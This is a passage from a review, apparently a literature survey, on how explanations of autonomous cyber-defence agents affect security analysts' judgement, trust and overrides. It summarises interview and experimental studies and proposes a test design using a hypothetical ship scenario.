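A team choosing explanations by their ratings would have ranked the sentence almost level with the video, although people who read the sentence did little better than chance. Those who were "very confident" after reading it were right only 20.8% of the time. The team would have ranked the reward forecast last, although it came second for accuracy.

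With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this is because the features people thought mattered for each goal differed from those that mattered to the neural network's output. An analyst could make a similar mistake with a SHAP chart by reading every score as evidence that A was protecting propulsion.

Each person in the study answered only four questions per explanation, several found the survey or the explanations confusing, and there was no group without an explanation. Despite these weaknesses, the study gives a strong reason to test what people understood rather than rely on their own ratings of their understanding.

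### Measures of what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure whether an explanation affects what people do, which they call actionability. They still see a use for ratings, which can indicate whether people will want to adopt a tool. For security work, a test of actionability also has to record whether each decision was right, because the explanations in the 40-decision example changed behaviour a great deal, much of it for the worse.

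The table applies several of their measures to the ship and adds fault-finding and overrides, which matter to anyone supervising a defender.

| Measure | Task for the analyst | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agents will do at step 6 | Useless if the explanation already gives the action, and sometimes easy to guess |
| Goal | Decide whether A puts security or service first | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
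| Change of input | Choose the change that would have made A leave P connected | Some explanations contain the answer |
| Faults | Report anything wrong with A's reasoning | Needs a list of known faults, and must count false reports too |
| Correct overrides | Reverse A's wrong actions and leave the right ones alone | Needs an agreed answer for every action |
| Time taken | Complete any of these tasks | Varies a lot between people for unrelated reasons |

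Predicting the next action is the easiest task to set up, but it reveals little about a long incident. A sub-goal (what the agent is working towards over the next few steps) is probably closer to the higher-level explanation that BMT's participants wanted. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the recordings by hand.

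Response times also need careful interpretation. In the Pacman study, people who read the sentence about the next action took longer to give correct answers than wrong ones. An analyst may answer slowly because the explanation is confusing or because they are thinking, but either delay matters on a live display.

### A test with good and poor agents

To separate the effect of an explanation from the quality of the agent, a study must have analysts judge both a good agent and a poor one, each with and without an explanation. The version without an explanation should leave out only the reasons and keep the network diagram, the timeline and the record of actions, because otherwise the study would also measure the value of that context.

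A useful explanation should raise D for both agents, raise trust in the good agent and lower trust in the poor one. If trust in both goes up, the explanation is persuading analysts to trust an agent regardless of how good it is. If ratings differ between the agents but D is the same with and without explanations, the analysts have been rating the agents rather than the explanations.

ARCD already has agents of very different quality. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, report that single agents defending the ship rarely won an episode, unlike pairs of agents. An analyst who watches the attacker win repeatedly doesn't need an explanation to see that the defender is bad, so the poor agent in a test of explanations should be one whose fault is hard to see from its actions.

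Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, propose building such agents by altering one agent in controlled ways to create "mutants", which people then rank. They use the term "explanation resolution" for how small a difference between agents an explanation can reveal. In their study, 10 people ranked six mutants that played a generalised form of noughts and crosses. The participants did well overall, but telling similar mutants apart required high-resolution explanations.

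For the ship, a developer could produce a mutant that responds to odd-numbered steps and otherwise behaves like A. The test would then include step 5 twice, with the same alerts and containment but different reasons. Analysts without explanations should judge the two actions alike, while those with good explanations should object to the mutant's reason even if they agree with the action. The study therefore needs separate questions about whether an action should stand and whether the agent should keep its authority.

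Another group should see a placebo, meaning a plausible reason written without access to the policy. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content could increase trust. If the placebo gets the same ratings as the real explanation, the ratings measure plausibility.

Half the analysts in each group would use a step-by-step view and decide during the incident whether to reverse each action. The other half would see a postmortem view of the whole episode and judge each action before learning the outcome. Another group would replay the incident one step at a time after it had ended, which would help separate the effects of timing and scope.

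Researchers should use many simulations, not a single outcome, to decide whether an action was right. They also need enough wrong actions to calculate D, so the good agent might be right in 30 of 40 selected decisions and the poor one in 20. Real agents should be wrong less often than that, and analysts who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them. The test would therefore probably make analysts seem more vigilant than they are during real shifts.

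It would also help to know what each analyst would have done without the agent, since accepting an action may only mean that the analyst already agreed with it. Asking just before the agent acts could itself reduce over-reliance, so the researchers could instead ask about the same incident a week earlier, mixed in with others.

The hardest part may be finding enough analysts. With 60 people in each of four groups, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points when they pooled groups, and 5.9 points between two single groups. With 15 in each group, the differences would have to be roughly twice as large to be detected as reliably. A team with few analysts could drop the comparison of views and have everyone judge both agents in random order. It should keep the poor agent, because if analysts judge only a good one, any explanation that persuades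 them to agree will score well.

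## What studies with security analysts have found

No published experiment seems to have tested security staff in that way. Apart from the BMT evaluation, researchers have mostly asked them about alerts, where a model flags a file or a connection and a person decides whether the warning is real before anybody acts on it. On the ship, A acts first and the analyst judges afterwards, so some findings about alerts probably won't apply there, though others should.

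### What practitioners ask for

Much of the earlier work consists of interviews. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, from front-line analysts to senior managers, about tools that classify things like files and network traffic as harmful or harmless. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar examples, and the flagged object's past record.

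Participants thought such explanations would help them check whether the model was right. They also wanted help understanding the attack and deciding what to do next, for example through links from the current event to earlier ones. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. These are opinions about examples, as participants did not use the explanations to do a task. Only three of the 18 listed incident response among their tasks, according to Mink and colleagues' supplement.

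Most of the practitioners studied saw accuracy as a key obstacle to adopting machine learning in security, and false alarms as the worst accuracy problem, although researchers often blame slow adoption on the lack of explanation. The practitioners did not always find rule-based tools easier to interpret, especially when the rules were complex or someone else had written them. For example, a contractor on a night shift could read the playbook rule that isolated a server and still not understand it.

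In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed several SOC analysts about SHAP and LIME, two methods of explaining alerts. LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. The interviews suggested that highlighting the features behind an alert can give analysts valuable insights, although the paper is short and presents initial findings.

The same two methods, SHAP and LIME, caused more trouble at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes adding them to a tool for analysts who test software. The tool's model predicts whether a Python file contains machine learning code, which may need extra testing. SHAP and LIME highlighted the words that counted for or against each prediction. The team included both partly as a safeguard, but users were confused when SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support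 for a prediction and LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. Some users also expected the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes.

The highlights did let one user raise a good question, which was whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print" that appear in all sorts of Python code. But users found going through highlighted words file by file a burden. Like participants in the BMT study, they asked for higher-level explanations that would not interrupt their work. Suh and colleagues based these observations on demonstrations and had not yet run a formal evaluation.

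The largest of these studies, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Many SOCs divide analysts into three tiers, and interviewees' preferences differed by tier.

| Tier and main work | People interviewed | Explanations they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 1: triages alerts | 9 | A short summary, known signs of attack and a recommended action |
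| 2: investigates and responds to incidents | 11 | An account linking alerts across systems and stages of an attack |
| 3: hunts for threats and does forensic work | 4 | The model's internal workings, its uncertainty and its behaviour over time |

The top-tier row covers only four people, so it is close to anecdotal. The paper gives few figures from the survey, so most of its conclusions rest on the interviews.

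Participants said they would look first at the key analysis and the immediate actions during an investigation. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores in real time. They also complained that tools explain one alert at a time, leaving the analyst to work out whether several alerts belong to the same attack. A similar problem arises at step 5, where the reason for containing P is what happened to S two steps earlier.

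Rastogi and colleagues summarise their findings as a curve on which trust rises as an explanation becomes more detailed, peaks, and then falls once the detail becomes overwhelming. The researchers assigned the trust scores themselves, based on what participants had said, rather than asking participants to rate their trust at different levels of detail. The paper prints scores for ten of the analysts, and the averages rise from 4.8 out of 10 for explanations of low complexity to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, with no fall. The fall may appear in the scores the paper leaves out, and several analysts said they skip long explanations when busy, but the curve is better read as a hypothesis.

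More worryingly, participants were willing to accept the output of a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One reasoned that information right 60% of the time could still save time in about 60% of cases. That may be sensible when a mistake wastes ten minutes on a harmless email, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to stop a ship's engines.

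### An explanation tool in a live team

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) studied whether analysts with a queue of alerts would open an explanation, which interviews can't show. They added an explanation to the software of a working incident response team. Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. One of their tools used a machine learning model to label PDFs and files containing macros as malicious or benign. The new explanation was a chart of the ten features that had most influenced the label, scored with a version of SHAP. Red bars pointed towards "malicious" and green bars towards "benign".

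The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, logged what analysts clicked on for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. Analysts opened the old explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new one for two of the eight promoted after it. The researchers also asked all eleven analysts to fill in a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one analyst completed it.

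Poor placement explains part of this, because the chart sat inside a collapsible menu in a separate program while the analysts made their decisions in the main dashboard. Some analysts had also missed the training session. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to expect that understanding the model's reasons would help with triage. The model was one of several detectors, which often contradicted one another, and the analysts could look at the suspicious file itself, so working out why one detector had flagged it was not the quickest way to reach a decision.

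The figures cover only the 17 promoted cases, so they don't show how often anyone opened an explanation for the other 2,817 alerts. Any attack that both the model and the analysts missed would be among those alerts.

The three people who maintained the model were more interested. They wanted clearer names for the features and wanted to see the model's confidence in each prediction, which the chart omitted. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, yet the analysts' decisions matched the model's in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite answer. If analysts tend to accept a model's label and maintainers then treat the analysts' decision as the truth, the maintainers can count the model's mistakes as correct predictions. Developers on the ship would run the same risk if they counted every containment that nobody reversed as correct.

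### Experiments that measured decisions

Researchers often test new explanation methods for security tools on technical measures but not with users. For example, in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) translate the reasons for a detector's decisions into terms that SOC analysts know, and compare their system with the best competing system on measures such as sparsity and stability.

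Three recent experiments measured people's decisions instead. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that picks out the context most relevant to an alert. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about blocking malicious internet domains.

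| | *ContextBuddy* | Rajhans | Roch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 non-experts | 12 security analysts, 12 graduate students with a security background | 139 people |
| Task | Classify intrusion alerts, four per condition | Classify 16 alerts as a threat, an anomaly or a false positive | Decide about blocking domains, with help from AI |
| Comparison | A baseline display and one with selected context | Four explanation styles, each used by everyone | With and without explanations, in separate groups |
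| Accuracy or performance | 65.4% and 86.5% | 65% to 82%, depending on style | No improvement |

The *ContextBuddy* result is the most impressive in the table, but it comes from the fewest people. In each condition, 13 people judged four alerts each, for a total of 52 decisions. The percentages correspond to 34 correct decisions with the baseline and 45 with selected context, an improvement of 11 decisions, or less than one per person. Treating the decisions as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 5 to 37 percentage points for the improvement, so the benefit could be slight or very large. Even that range is approximate, because each person made several decisions, so they are not really independent, and with so few alerts, one unusually easy or hard alert could shift the result a good deal.

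People also worked faster with selected context, taking 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. The researchers calculated the study's statistical power after collecting the data, but such a calculation mostly restates the observed effect and can't show that 13 people were enough. An iterative version of the assistant did no better than the baseline, so some ways of offering context may not help.

Still, *ContextBuddy* participants who were given selected context did better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time, so they were apparently adding something of their own. Participants in the used-car experiment did not outperform the AI. It is unclear whether working analysts would gain as much from selected context, because they may already know which information to look at first.

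Rajhans gave everyone the same alert details and varied only the explanation. A confidence display showed the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Written reasons ran to two or three sentences. A counterfactual showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats, and sometimes let people adjust the values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and revealed written reasons on request.

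| | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual styles both led to significantly better accuracy than the other two styles, but did not differ significantly from each other. Analysts liked the counterfactual as a way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. On the ship, an equivalent explanation would be "A would probably have left P connected if S had raised no alert."

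Everyone in the study received an explanation, so it can't show that even the best style was better than none. The paper calls its trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust. The paper doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, which would be needed to tell good reliance from bad. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the sample as small and the design advice as preliminary. The tasks took only about 20 seconds each, much less than those in *ContextBuddy*, so they may have left out much of an ordinary investigation.

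Roch and colleagues ran by far the largest of the three experiments and got the least encouraging result. Explanations did not improve performance or build trust, and people with knowledge of the field reported lower trust after using the AI with explanations. Explanations also did not increase the perceived task load. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI divided good domains from bad ones created doubt. For instance, an analyst who looks mainly at when a domain was registered might be uneasy to learn that the AI gives more weight to the spelling of the domain name.

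Lower trust would be appropriate if the AI was relying on weak evidence. But if people had learned when to distrust it, they should have made better decisions, and their performance did not improve. A small benefit could have gone undetected, because 139 people, even split into two equal groups, are only enough to reliably detect a difference of at least about half a standard deviation.

This experiment is the closest of the three to automated response, because blocking a domain is a modest remedial action. However, a person still decides, with advice, whether to block it, and a blocked domain is usually easier to restore than a propulsion controller.

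*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes simulated SOC scenarios in which the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts influenced how much people relied on an AI triage tool. The wording proposed earlier for SHAP scores could also affect reliance if analysts agree more readily with "for containing P" than with the number it replaces.

### Expertise and role

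Explanations helped the non-experts in *ContextBuddy* a lot, but people with domain knowledge in the domain-blocking experiment had more difficulty and were no more accurate. This is perhaps because explanations show novices what to look at, while experienced people already have criteria and notice where the AI departs from them. But the two experiments also used different tasks and explanations, so expertise may not explain the difference. Rajhans had analysts and students do the same tasks, which could have settled the question, but doesn't report accuracy separately for the two groups.

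Rajhans found that novices read the written reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them without question, while several practitioners hesitated to trust free prose. The paper still recommends written reasons as the main explanation for junior analysts, with the counterfactual available if they want more. Given these findings, junior analysts should probably see something that prompts a check, such as a link to the alert from S, before they read a fluent paragraph about it.

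Experience is also different from role. A senior incident responder may understand SHAP but have no use for it during an incident. The people who wanted to see the model's internal workings were the maintainers at Sandia, the threat hunters interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues, and the developers in the BMT study. All of them have to judge the model or investigate in depth.

Even a single analyst's needs change with the task. Participants told Rastogi and colleagues that they skip long explanations when time is short but look for detail when writing reports or doing forensic work. This supports tailoring explanations to the step-by-step or postmortem view before tailoring them to the analyst's job title.

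### What analysts say and what they do

Across the interviews, security staff generally wanted explanations. Suh and colleagues found that users welcomed any explanation, even though they struggled to understand the ones they got. But the Sandia team had explanations available for months and seldom opened them. Interviews are still useful, because analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that feature scores wouldn't be the first thing they looked at, which is much like the behaviour the Sandia logs recorded.

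Interviews seem better at predicting which explanations analysts will open than which will improve their decisions. In Rajhans's experiment, the confidence display imposed the lowest workload but led to the worst accuracy. The counterfactual explanation was hard work to use but led to much better decisions. Analysts praised the hybrid, which also led to the highest accuracy, so they sometimes prefer the explanation that helps them most.

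Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations redistribute mental effort without eliminating it, as analysts shift their attention from the signal to the explanation. A team that measures only the time spent examining alerts could see that time fall even if the work feels no easier to the analysts.

### Context against reasons from the model

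Practitioners often describe a good explanation as one that gives context. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate this with a failed login. A standard method would highlight the words "failed password" and "admin" in the log. They recommend explaining that the same address has tried several machines, that "admin" isn't a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign. An analyst would prefer the second explanation, but the model may never have received some of those facts, as with the ship's location at step 5.

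The experiments seem to agree, since selected context helped in *ContextBuddy* and explanations of the AI's decisions did not help in the domain-blocking experiment. However, they used different tasks, and one involved 13 non-experts while the other involved 139 people. Nobody appears to have run a fair comparison, which would give the same analysts similar cases with context only, the model's reasons only, both, and neither.

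Rajhans's results suggest that the way the AI's reasons were presented affected participants' accuracy. All participants had the same details about each alert, including correlated events and the machine's risk score, yet accuracy varied by 17 percentage points between styles. It is hard to explain the result for the hybrid, which combined the two styles that did worst on their own.

### When the agent has already acted

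At their best, explanations help people test a recommendation instead of just accepting it, and let them do better than either they or the AI could alone, as selected context seems to have done in *ContextBuddy*. Part of this should carry over to step 5, where the analyst has to decide whether to restore P, because choosing the most relevant facts from a crowded screen is the same skill as in triage. But containing P also revealed that it was infected, which already answers the question that takes up most of a triage analyst's time. Selected context would be more useful for what remains uncertain, such as whether C is infected and how long the ship can manage without propulsion. The triage results should apply more directly on a real network, where isolating a machine may reveal nothing about its condition.

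The argument against explanations is that the largest experiment found no benefit from them, and analysts in a live team mostly ignored them because they had better evidence. Building explanations that nobody reads is a waste, and analysts who do read them may be persuaded to accept a mistake. This is a good reason to keep feature scores off the live screen. An analyst can check P's own logs instead, just as the Sandia analysts could examine a suspicious PDF.

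The Sandia figures are a weaker argument against explaining the agent at all. Once an analyst has established that a PDF is malicious, it hardly matters why the detector flagged it. But after step 5, somebody still has to decide how much authority A should keep. Losing propulsion also gives people a stronger reason to ask why than another alert in a queue does. BMT's participants cared more about the reason for an action when they disagreed with it, so the Sandia figures probably underestimate how much people would want an explanation when an agent has just stopped the engines.

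Ignoring an alert leaves a machine running, but ignoring a containment that has already happened leaves it offline. Singh and Mulgund report that the prospect of having to defend the decision affects when security professionals override an AI. After step 5, an analyst who restores P has to justify doing so, while leaving it isolated can look like the safe choice. A persuasive explanation might then help keep a mistaken containment in place for hours, though no study seems to have measured this.

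The opposite can happen when a tool fails early. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes "persistent resistance", in which analysts remain sceptical even after the tool has improved. If A's first containment on a new ship stops a healthy controller, the crew's analysts may keep reversing A's actions after developers have fixed the fault. Explaining what has changed might help, but that too is untested.

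In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts about levels of AI autonomy, from advice, through approval and veto, to fully automatic action. Most were senior managers, who decide how much authority an agent gets. The experts weighed their trust in the AI against the type of task, the benefits and the risks, and the AI's transparency particularly influenced their trust. They wanted people to remain responsible for taking the organisation's circumstances into account in final decisions. The experts gave views on AI tools in general and were not shown a particular action to judge.

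The group's later experiment complicates this. If explanations lower trust among people who know the field, a manager may require A to explain its reasoning before letting it stop propulsion without asking, then refuse permission after reading the explanation. Refusing would be good if the explanation exposed a real fault, but if the reasoning was only unlike a person's, the ship would lose a fast and effective defender.
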